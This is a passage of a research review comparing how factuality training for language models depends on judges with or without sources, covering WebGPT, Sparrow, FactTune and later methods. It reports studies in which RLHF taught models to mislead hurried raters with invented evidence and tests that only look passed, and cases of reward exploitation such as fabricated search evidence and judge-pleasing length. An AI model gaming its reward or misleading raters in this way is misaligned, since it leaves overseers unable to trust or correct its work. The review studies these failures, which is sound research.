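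Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn them and cited the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported because they were following a rule to judge each answer by its quote. Their comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true, so better sources would not have helped them.

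Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in requiring answers to be supported by a quote. If nobody has written that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, a truthful model has nothing to quote. Proving that "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would take a list of every president's occupation. A true answer can also fail because its quote is incomplete. GopherCite correctly identified Castleford as a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, but raters marked the answer unsupported because the quote mentioned only the rugby.

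Raters can also approve a false claim because the cited page is wrong or because the quote comes from a study that others failed to replicate. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

All of these errors are worse when the model and the raters share their sources. If a page is wrong, the model repeats its error, the rater approves the claim because the page supports it, and the reward makes the claim more common. In WebGPT and GopherCite, the model chose the evidence that raters used to grade it. A judge that ran its own search might find a page that contradicted the claim.

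So "judge with sources" covers judges of very different quality. Raters who are given quotes judge whether a passage supports a claim, which is easier than judging whether the claim is true, and the two judgments often agree. But a disappointing result from a system that relies on quotes is only weak evidence against the rater-limited hypothesis, because the raters could still be wrong about what is true.

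### Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended GopherCite's method to conversation with Sparrow, which was built on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. For each reply, Sparrow could write a search query and read one fragment of a web page from Google's results. Raters saw that fragment next to the reply.

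Raters chose the best of four replies from the model, two written with search and two without. Their choices trained a preference reward model. A second reward model estimated whether a reply broke one of a set of rules, such as the rule against financial advice. Reinforcement learning used both scores. The finished system also wrote eight replies each time, four with search, and showed the one that scored best.

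This four-way choice comes close to an experiment on the raters, since they judged answers with and without evidence side by side. But all the choices were used to train a single reward model. Even a reward model trained only on the replies without evidence would not have learned from uninformed judgments, because the raters could have read the relevant facts in the other two replies.

When Sparrow showed evidence on a factual turn, raters found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time (220 turns). A version of Chinchilla that had only a written prompt and always searched managed 61% (1,983 turns). The denominator matters here, because Sparrow showed evidence on only 84% of the turns where raters wanted it. As a share of all those turns, supported replies come to about 66% for Sparrow and 61% for the prompted model, so a gap of 17 points shrinks to about 5. Much of the headline gain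 came from choosing when to show evidence. (A reply without evidence can still be true, so this is a count of supported replies, not accurate ones.)

To measure accuracy, Glaese and colleagues collected 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla without search, and some of the researchers checked the claims themselves. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies entirely true, against 44% of the baseline's, excluding replies they were unsure about and replies with no checkable claim. The two systems differed in search, reward training and the choice among eight replies, so Glaese and colleagues attribute the improvement to the search results and the training together.

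Two other tests each change fewer things at once. On TriviaQA, the team ran the reward-trained model with and without evidence, and evidence raised accuracy in every demographic category of question. The judge is the same in both conditions, so the gain comes from the added facts. The other test switched evidence off and compared reward-trained models with prompted Chinchilla. This is nearly the "judge only" comparison, because the answers were closed-book and the reward came from raters who had seen sources. Raters much preferred the reward-trained models. But the test measured only preference and rule-breaking, and the rater-limited hypothesis casts doubt on preferences between answers without sources.

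Training also seems to have made the model less willing to abstain. On questions about social groups that the text didn't settle, where "I don't know" was the correct answer, the reward-trained model showed more bias than the prompted one. Glaese and colleagues attribute much of the increase to fewer abstentions. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that a scoring rule can encourage guessing no matter how well informed the judge is.

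### The missing comparison

The table sorts the tests by the cells of the grid that they compare.

| Cells compared | WebGPT | GopherCite | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, neither | GPT-3 on TruthfulQA | Gopher on TruthfulQA | Prompted Chinchilla in conversation |
| Model only, neither | Imitation-trained WebGPT on TriviaQA | None | None for accuracy |
| Both, model only | Reward against imitation | Reinforcement learning against imitation | Sparrow against Chinchilla prompted to search |
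| Both, judge only | None | None | Evidence on and off on TriviaQA |
| Judge only, neither | None | None | Preference and rule-breaking only |

Even these placements are loose, because the grid's upper row is for models trained on grades from a judge without sources. The models in those cells had never trained on a judge's grades or, in GopherCite's case, had already learned from answers that informed raters selected. The tests can therefore show that feedback from informed raters improved a model that could search, but not that the raters needed the sources.

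The teams also assumed that quotes made the raters more accurate. WebGPT reports that pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time and argues that references improve agreement, but it gives no figure for raters who worked without references. Even higher agreement would not show that the raters were more accurate, since the same misleading quote could fool both raters in a pair.

Later researchers still commonly use search and reinforcement learning, but often replace the rater with an automatic check. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes small search agents trained this way and adds the controls that the early systems lacked. One gives the untrained model the same prompt and search tool, and another gives it retrieved passages directly. The paper also reports a test that changes only the reward. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts, rewarding the agent for finding the necessary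 evidence as well as for answering correctly raised the share of questions on which it found all of that evidence from 18.5% to 27.4%. On MuSiQue, a similar set, the share rose only from 4.8% to 5.5%.

Checking answers against a key has the opposite weakness to checking them against sources, because it can reward a true answer that has no support. *SOAR* (2026) describes a case in which Search-R1, another search agent, failed to find the evidence it needed, made some up and still reached the right answer. A reward based only on the final answer would reward this behavior, whereas GopherCite's raters would have had no genuine quote to approve.

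Other researchers kept the evidence check but let only the judge, not the model, retrieve documents. Tian and colleagues did this with Wikipedia, and later work did it with Binary RAR and with rewards based on the fact-checking program VeriScore.

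## Human judges with too little time, and a reward model given extra facts

A source is of little use to a rater who has no time to read it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters everything they needed to check an answer, but only a few minutes to do it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### Three minutes with the whole story

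One task was reading comprehension, using stories from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. A rater who could see the story, the question, both answers and the model's argument then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

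The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They judged answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

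These hurried raters took no part in the training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a general reward model, built from users' preferences on the website Chatbot Arena, and another with a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. For the programming task, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

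| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. True correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, reports a change of −1.8 points under the general reward. With the task-specific reward, raters were less accurate than chance.

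Training made the model's answers harder to check, and the raters put in no less effort. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which raters noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout let the rater find the mistake.

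Raters can therefore miss a large share of errors even when the source is in front of them, and training can increase that share. But this does not show that bad judging caused the errors. The model chose the right answer about 52% of the time before training with the general reward and about 50% afterwards, which is what guessing would give. The reward can therefore explain at most two points of the roughly 50% error rate, since the rest was present before training.

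That count covers only the choice of answer. The arguments also contained made-up evidence, both before and after training, but Wen and colleagues do not report how often. So the number of false statements could have risen while the number of wrong choices stayed about the same.

### What the reward model could not see

The reading experiment has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model received the story. Each scored an argument from only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but could not check the facts against the story.

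The model being trained could not read much of each story either, because the code cut it to fit a limit of 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model eventually chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. A model with so little of the story can't raise its reward by being right more often, so it is unsurprising that it learned to argue better.

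They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is strong evidence that the missing text mattered, but it does not show whether the model being trained or the reward model needed it. Like a before-and-after report on WebGPT, it compares giving the information to both with giving it to neither. A model that can read the story might have improved even with a fairly poor reward model. Chandna and colleagues also tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown that raters would catch the repaired model's errors more easily.

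According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues consider the limits realistic because human evaluation also involves limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, which in effect imitates a rater with no time to open the source, but a weaker one for cutting text that the answering model needs.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, which may have hurt the model's programs, but the judge ran real tests. It also imitated the raters fairly well, since its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.59, almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The programming result is therefore better evidence that a judge making only a few checks can train a model to pass light checks. It doesn't show whether the same happens with facts about the world, because raters can't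 test a biography by running it as they can a program.

In an appendix experiment, Wen and colleagues changed only the judge. They rewarded the reading model when it chose the right answer and the programming model when its program passed every test. Correctness increased, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than under the original rewards.

This comes close to comparing "judge only" with "neither", and it supports the remedy's second condition, that accurate judgments make the model more accurate. It probably overstates what a rater with sources could achieve, because an answer key is never wrong. The reading model still had only shortened stories, so it may have learned which kind of answer tends to be correct rather than how to read the evidence.

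### How much evidence helps human fact-checkers

The remedy's other condition is that sources make raters more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, the company's model. Crowdworkers decided whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of high-quality raters. The crowdworkers could search the web for themselves. On average, 75.1% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that also searched the web. (FLAME and FENCE, two methods of training for factuality, come with similar comparisons of automatic judges with and without documents.)

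The team then gave separate groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. Crowdworkers were right 69.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. This was the only one of nine kinds of help that produced a statistically significant overall improvement.

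Showing people more of the AI's output led them to trust it too much. Crowdworkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well as quotations were right up to 86% of the time when its verdict was correct. When its verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. With quotations alone, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was no worse than without help (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance).

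*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar pattern when people check AI-generated answers against a reference document. They worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full document, at about the same quality. They were also fast with an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer, but they relied on it too heavily and became less accurate. A few well-chosen passages might therefore help a rater with three minutes and a 5,000-token story more than an AI's explanation would, although neither study tested passages on answers trained to persuade.

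The four-point gain in Jain and colleagues' experiment measures how much it helps crowdworkers to have someone else find the evidence, because the unaided crowdworkers could already search. A rater who could not look anything up would presumably do worse than 69.3%, so the gap between having sources and having none is probably larger than four points.

The gain also faded in a later round, when the same pool of crowdworkers had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer measurably improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. Practice seems to have helped at least as much as the evidence, though the two gains come from different sets of sentences.

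None of these verdicts trained a model, but the earlier worked example, in which a perfect judge cut the error rate from 70% to 24%, gives an idea of what four points might be worth. Now suppose that the judge's verdict is right with probability $q$, whether or not the response is false. A response that isn't false earns $q$ on average and a false one earns $1-q$, so at the optimum training multiplies the odds of an error-free response by

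$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2q-1}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ as before, the error rate falls to about 52% when $q = 0.693$ and to about 48% when $q = 0.733$. Even the better judge leaves the model with twice as many errors as a perfect judge would. Practised crowdworkers at 82.7% would bring the rate down to about 39%.

These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are random and so average out over many verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the mistakes were systematic because raters tended to accept well-argued answers, which a model can learn to write. Training can exploit systematic mistakes, so they do more damage than random ones at the same average accuracy.

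### Captions for the reward model

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a reward model extra facts and used its scores to train a version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. When LLaVA hallucinates, it typically describes something that isn't in the image.

Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to look at each image, compare two answers, and choose the one with fewer hallucinations, considering helpfulness only if neither answer had any. They collected about 10,000 such preferences and trained a reward model on them. The reward model also received the image, but in early experiments it sometimes missed hallucinations because it started as a copy of the model it was grading and was just as poor at interpreting images.

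The remedy was to add text about the image to the reward model's input, both during training on the preferences and when scoring answers. For most questions, this text was five human-written captions of the image. Some multiple-choice questions instead came with written explanations of the correct answer. The answering model still received only the image and question.

All four versions in the table have 7 billion parameters and the same training before reinforcement learning.

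| Training | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Standard, 7-billion-parameter reward model | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Standard, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| With added facts, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

MMBench measures the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly. POPE tests whether the model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, and its score falls both when the model misses objects and when it invents them. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 rates general answer quality. MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and GPT-4 scores the answers using a human-written reference.

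The last two rows show the effect of adding facts, which raised scores by 2.5 points on MMBench, 0.7 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.3 on MMHal-Bench, but lowered POPE by 1.2. Using a larger reward model raised LLaVA-Bench by much more, 5.6 points, but made no difference on MMHal-Bench.

However, the last version added two penalties along with the facts, one for choosing a wrong option on questions with a known answer and one for long responses. The first could explain much of the gain on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, and the second could explain the gain on MMHal-Bench. Sun and colleagues say that standard training failed on MMHal-Bench because the model learned to please the judge with longer answers, and they warn that short or evasive answers can score well on this test. Without a version that has the captions but not the penalties, we can't tell how much the captions contributed.

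The average score on MMHal-Bench also doesn't show how often the model hallucinated, which Sun and colleagues report as the share of the 96 answers containing a hallucination. This rate was 67% before reinforcement learning and 68% after training with added facts, a difference of about one answer. In a larger model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 55% to 57%. Sun and colleagues give no such rate for standard reinforcement learning, so the captions may have prevented an increase, but they did not bring the rate below its starting point.

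The crowdworkers in this study could check the facts because they had the picture in front of them. On the rater-limited hypothesis, their preferences should have removed a good part of the hallucination. Perhaps they did not because the reward model reproduced their judgments poorly, in which case better-informed raters would not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues also blame an earlier stage of training, which involved neither the raters nor the reward model. In that stage, the model imitated written answers. GPT-4 had composed many of these from text descriptions of the images, and some contained errors. Such answers are also written without knowledge of what the model can make out in a picture, so imitating them teaches it to guess.

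Unlike a closed-book model, LLaVA has the evidence in its input when it answers a question about an image, and a better judge can teach it to describe only what is in the image. In the grid, this corresponds to comparing "both" with "model only".

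## Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality: Wikipedia scores against the model's own confidence

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues trained closed-book models with two automatic judges. One uses Wikipedia, and the other relies only on a language model's own confidence. This comparison is closer to "judge only" against "neither" than any in WebGPT, GopherCite or Sparrow. The experiments date from 2023 and use the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat, which are small and old by present standards.

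### From sampled answers to preference pairs

One task was to write short biographies of well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. The other was to answer six questions about each of 200 common medical conditions, 150 for training and 50 for testing. Every person and condition has a Wikipedia article, and none of the test people or conditions appear in the training prompts.

Llama-1 wrote ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question in the training set. GPT-3.5 split every answer into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951". The judge scored each claim, and the answer's score was the average. Tian and colleagues then paired up all the answers to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. This gives up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 for the 296 people, and up to 15 pairs per medical question, or 13,500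 for the 900 questions.

The label records only which answer scored higher, so it is the same whether a biography with 81% of its claims supported is paired with one at 80% or one at 30%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that such pairs worked less well on the newer Qwen3 models. It kept only the two answers furthest apart in factuality, and only if their lengths differed by less than 10%.

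Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, and this imitation-trained model is the baseline in the results. The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It turns the earlier formula for the optimal model round to find the reward that would make any given model optimal:

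$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) .$$

Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. If $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse, the difference is

$$d = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} ,$$

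and DPO minimizes $-\log\big(1/(1+e^{-d})\big)$, using the same link between score differences and preferences as WebGPT's reward model. At the start $d$ is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

### Two ways to score a claim

FactTune-FS scores answers with FactScore, an existing fact-checking program. FactScore uses a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, to classify whether the Wikipedia article on the person or condition supports each claim. An answer's score is the share of its claims classified as supported.

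FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 answers it 20 times, and a simple word-matching rule groups the answers that agree. If the largest group has 14 answers, the claim scores 0.70. The reward is self-scored when Llama-1 is the model being trained, but the confidence scores used to train Llama-2 also came from Llama-1, the older model.

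The MC score doesn't depend on whether the claim agrees with the largest group of sampled answers. Suppose a biography gives Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1951, and 18 of the 20 sampled answers give the correct year, 1955. The false claim scores 0.90, the same as a true one would. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism. The score is therefore higher for biographies that stick to subjects on which Llama-1 is consistent, but it doesn't separate the right date from the wrong one. It works as a guide to truth only because, when Llama-1 answers consistently, it mostly writes that same answer in the biography.

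### Counts and percentages

The table gives the average number of correct and wrong claims per answer on the test prompts, as FactScore counted them. For medical answers, a correct claim also had to be relevant to the question.

| Model and training | Biographies: correct | Wrong | % correct | Medical: correct | Wrong | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, imitation only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 56.8 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 63.0 |
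| Llama-1, FS | 14.81 | 3.75 | 81.2 | 10.88 | 4.50 | 70.7 |
| Llama-1, MC | 10.59 | 2.94 | 78.3 | 12.31 | 6.88 | 64.2 |
| Llama-2, imitation only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
| Llama-2, FS | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5 | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| Llama-2, MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat as released | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8 | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat, FS | 19.94 | 4.06 | 83.1 | 9.38 | 5.25 | 68.2 |
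| Llama-2-Chat, MC | 20.91 | 4.84 | 81.2 | 10.34 | 5.69 | 64.5 |

FS and MC removed almost the same number of errors from Llama-2's biographies, but the number of true claims rose by 40% under FS and fell by 7% under MC. MC therefore produced something close to a selectivity gain. On Llama-1, MC removed more errors than FS but also lost 23% of the true claims.

On medical questions, however, MC made Llama-1's answers longer, with more true claims but also slightly more false ones. On Llama-2, MC removed 1.95 errors per answer, compared with 3.28 for FS.

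Dividing MC's gain in percent correct by FS's gain gives the share that a judge without sources could obtain.

| Starting model | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 88% | 16% |
| Llama-2 | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 77% | 20% |

Confidence may work so much worse for medicine partly because of the questions. A question about a disease's symptoms has many right answers, unlike one about a birthplace, so a model that knows all the symptoms can give 20 different correct answers and look unsure. One of the worked examples in GPT-3.5's instructions also turns a claim into a yes-or-no question about whether the signs of breast cancer include a lump. If a model wrote a false symptom and then confidently answered "no" when asked about it, the false claim would score highly. Both explanations are guesses, and sampling noise could also matter with only 50 medical conditions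 in the test set.

Llama-1's biographies may simply have been easy to improve. DoLa, which picks words by contrasting the predictions of a model's layers, uses no judge and no further training, yet it raised the imitation-trained Llama-1 from 56.8% to 75.4% correct on biographies, about three quarters of the FS gain. But it did not improve Llama-2's biographies, and it lowered the percentage correct on Llama-1's medical answers.

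### More true claims without new facts

The FS judge's verdicts covered the 296 training people, so Llama-2 could not have learned from them where a test person was born. Yet its biographies of the test people gained an average of 4.87 true claims. Of these, 3.19 offset an equal drop in false claims, and the other 1.68 increased the total number of claims.

Training can replace some false claims with true ones by favouring answers that were already likely. Suppose a model gives the right birth year 60% of the time and each of three wrong years 13.3% of the time. If training shifts probability towards the most likely answer, for instance by squaring each probability and rescaling, the right year rises to 87% without the model being given the date. The same shift does harm when the most likely answer is wrong. A right answer at 20%, with wrong ones at 50% and 30%, falls to about 11%. The shift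 therefore increases the number of true claims only if the model's most likely answers are mostly right, which is more likely for famous people than for obscure ones.

The sample biographies of the Indian businessman Mukesh Ambani show a fact that was there to be found. The imitation-trained Llama-1 wrote that he was born in Mumbai. Both the FS and MC versions gave Aden, in Yemen, which is correct. The MC judge had no document to learn this from, so Llama-1's weights must already have held it. (Single samples cannot show that training caused the change, since the untrained model might have written Aden on another try.)

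The model can also change the subject, replacing a guess about an obscure prize with a well-known film. Selection of this kind can raise factuality scores considerably with almost no new content. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used web searches to mark each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then had GPT-5 rewrite the model's answers using only the reliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the average share of supported claims rose 12 points, from 67.79% to 79.80%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. However, the same program both marked the steps and scored the results.

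Some of Llama-2's FS gain may also come from recovering knowledge that its imitation stage had suppressed. That stage trained it to copy the biographies of Llama-1, a weaker model, and it then made only 12.19 true claims per biography. Llama-2-Chat, which was built on the same pretrained model but did not go through that stage, made 19.03. This comparison is only suggestive, because Llama-2-Chat's biographies are also longer.

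These mechanisms combine better recall with changes in which topics the model covers. Short questions that require an answer would separate the two effects, but the tests used only biographies and paragraph-length medical answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes recall an explicit target. It builds a checklist of verified facts from answers the model gave before this training, then rewards the model for covering them. A second reward, for truthfulness, needs no retrieval.

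### What this does to the rater-limited hypothesis

On biographies of famous people, a judge that had no knowledge beyond Llama-1's own achieved about three quarters or more of the improvement in percent correct. Most of that gain therefore did not depend on the judge having documents. On medical questions, at least half of the gain did depend on the judge having them.

But the MC judge can partly tell true statements from false ones, because models tend to give consistent answers when they have learned a fact and varying answers when they haven't. The result therefore fits the idea that accurate judging makes models more truthful, but counts against the narrower idea that a judge needs sources to be accurate. Human raters without sources may do worse than MC did, because someone who reads one polished biography can't tell how often the model would have written something else.

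The study has no arm with such raters. The closest available comparison is with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, and its results fit the hypothesis poorly. Its answers were 74.8% correct on biographies and 63.6% on medical questions, compared with 70.1% and 63.5% for the imitation-trained Llama-2, which was trained without human ratings. The comparison is loose because the imitation-trained model had copied Llama-1's mistakes, but it provides no evidence that human ratings made answers less accurate.

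Training Chat further with the Wikipedia judge removed 37% of the false claims from its biographies but only 5% from its medical answers. If poor ratings had caused most of those claims, one might expect a better judge to remove more of them. But one more round of training on answers from a different model may be too little to undo the effects of the earlier training.

### How far to trust the scores

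"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" used FactScore to train FactTune-FS and then to grade both versions. This gives FS an advantage, since it could learn to write the kind of claim that FactScore counts as correct, so the shares in the table may understate what MC achieved.

To check for this, Tian and colleagues hired people to fact-check Llama-1's answers against specified Wikipedia articles. After FS training, the share of correct claims rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The 26-point gain on biographies is about what FactScore measured, but the 18-point gain on medical questions is well below FactScore's 27. The improvement is therefore real, though FactScore overstated it in medicine. The people did not check MC's answers, so the comparison between FS and MC rests on FactScore alone.

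The human checkers also used Wikipedia, so their check cannot detect a bias towards what Wikipedia contains. That bias can be large. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rechecked biography claims from newer models and found that passages from the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A model trained on Wikipedia-based scores may learn to prefer facts that an encyclopedia would include, which is not the same as making fewer false claims.

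Results elsewhere also depend on the yardstick. When *Mask-DPO* (2025) compared its own method, which masks parts of each answer during DPO, with FactTune, it led by 20.7 points under one fact-checking program and by 2.9 under FactScore. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compared a reward for agreement among a model's answers with a reward for word overlap with a reference answer. Agreement won by 59.0% to 52.0% when a language model judged accuracy, and lost by 23.5% to 37.4% on a measure of word overlap. (That model also had retrieved documents, so the comparison says little about closed-book answers.)

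GPT-3.5 also complicates the comparison, because it extracted the claims for both scoring methods and wrote the questions for MC. It did not judge whether the claims were true, but it was a stronger model than Llama-1. Tian and colleagues also tried a version without GPT-3.5 that resampled the names and other entities in each answer. That version got 69.3% correct on biographies, while versions that used GPT-3.5 got between 77.8% and 84.0%. Across all these variants, the medical result ranged from 66.0% to 71.1%. Changing how the confidence score is built can therefore shift the medical result by as much as the whole gain from MC in some of the comparisons above.

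Fine-tuning changed the style of the answers as well as their accuracy. GPT-4 rated FS answers as less conversational than the baseline's in 77.5% of cases for Llama-1 and 65.6% for Llama-2. Sentences became simpler, and some biographies were no longer chronological. Simple sentences are easier to split into claims and check against an encyclopedia, so part of the measured gain could come from the phrasing.

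### Later self-scored rewards

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) also sampled answers, scored them with the model itself and trained with DPO, but it had the model evaluate each claim directly. This fixes the flaw that let a false birth year score 0.90. The method still used GPT-3.5 to extract claims, according to *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*. That paper's own method, ACPO, needs no larger model. ACPO samples 30 answers to each question and treats every sentence as a claim. A small text-embedding model groups similar sentences from all the answers. A sentence adds a point to its answer's score if its group contains at least two sentences, and otherwise subtracts one. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.

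The ACPO paper compares its self-scored method with FactAlign, a 2024 method that checks claims against retrieved Wikipedia text. Both methods used the same 2,097 training prompts. The self-scored method had a higher percentage of correct claims in three of four settings, and its average across all four was 1.95 points higher. Multiplying these percentages by the reported number of claims gives approximate counts of correct claims, which are less favorable to the self-scored method.

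| True / false claims per answer | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general questions | 97 / 24 | 100 / 20 | 118 / 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, biographies | 34 / 27 | 32 / 24 | 39 / 29 |
| Phi-3, general questions | 70 / 20 | 92 / 21 | 60 / 11 |
| Phi-3, biographies | 37 / 52 | 48 / 53 | 35 / 32 |

ACPO made Llama-3 write more, and its answers contained slightly more false claims than before training. It made Phi-3 write less, which removed many false claims and some true ones. FactAlign did nearly the opposite in each case. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so we can't isolate the effect of having sources from this table.

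FactAlign may also be a weak baseline. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with it and four other methods, and found that none substantially improved on the starting model. FactAlign's published version did improve on its own starting model, but their reproduction in the original setup did not. They ran each method once, with smaller training budgets than the originals, and did not test FactTune. Even so, matching an evidence-backed method means less if that method's own gain is in doubt.

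*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) offers a rare comparison with human judges. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. This worked as well as training on the correct labels for TruthfulQA, and better than training on crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The Alpaca result fits the view that human raters are a weak point, but Alpaca measures general assistant behaviour more than factual accuracy. In mathematics, *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for its own certainty worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

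Confidence fails as a reward when the model is sure of something false. *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) cites work in which models exploited a reward for agreement when the majority answer was wrong. Common misconceptions are an obvious danger, since a model may repeat one 20 times out of 20. Rewarding that consistency will reinforce the misconception, which an outside source can correct.

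A reward can also combine both kinds of information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims from Gemma-3-12B by web search, and trained small classifiers (probes) to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activations. During reinforcement learning, these probes replaced the searches and rewarded Gemma for retracting or correcting claims that another probe had flagged as doubtful.

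The full system, which flags claims, inserts corrections as the model writes and picks the best of 32 attempts at each correction, made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 points of that reduction came from the trained model writing more accurately by itself. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims does not explain the improvement. Prasad and colleagues also asked Gemma to give its proposed corrections written grades from 1 to 10. When used to choose among 256 attempts, the probes outperformed those grades by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations evidently held more information about which corrections were right than its written grades did, but the researchers needed web-checked labels to learn how to extract it.

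## FLAME and FENCE: retrieved text as an example to imitate and as a check

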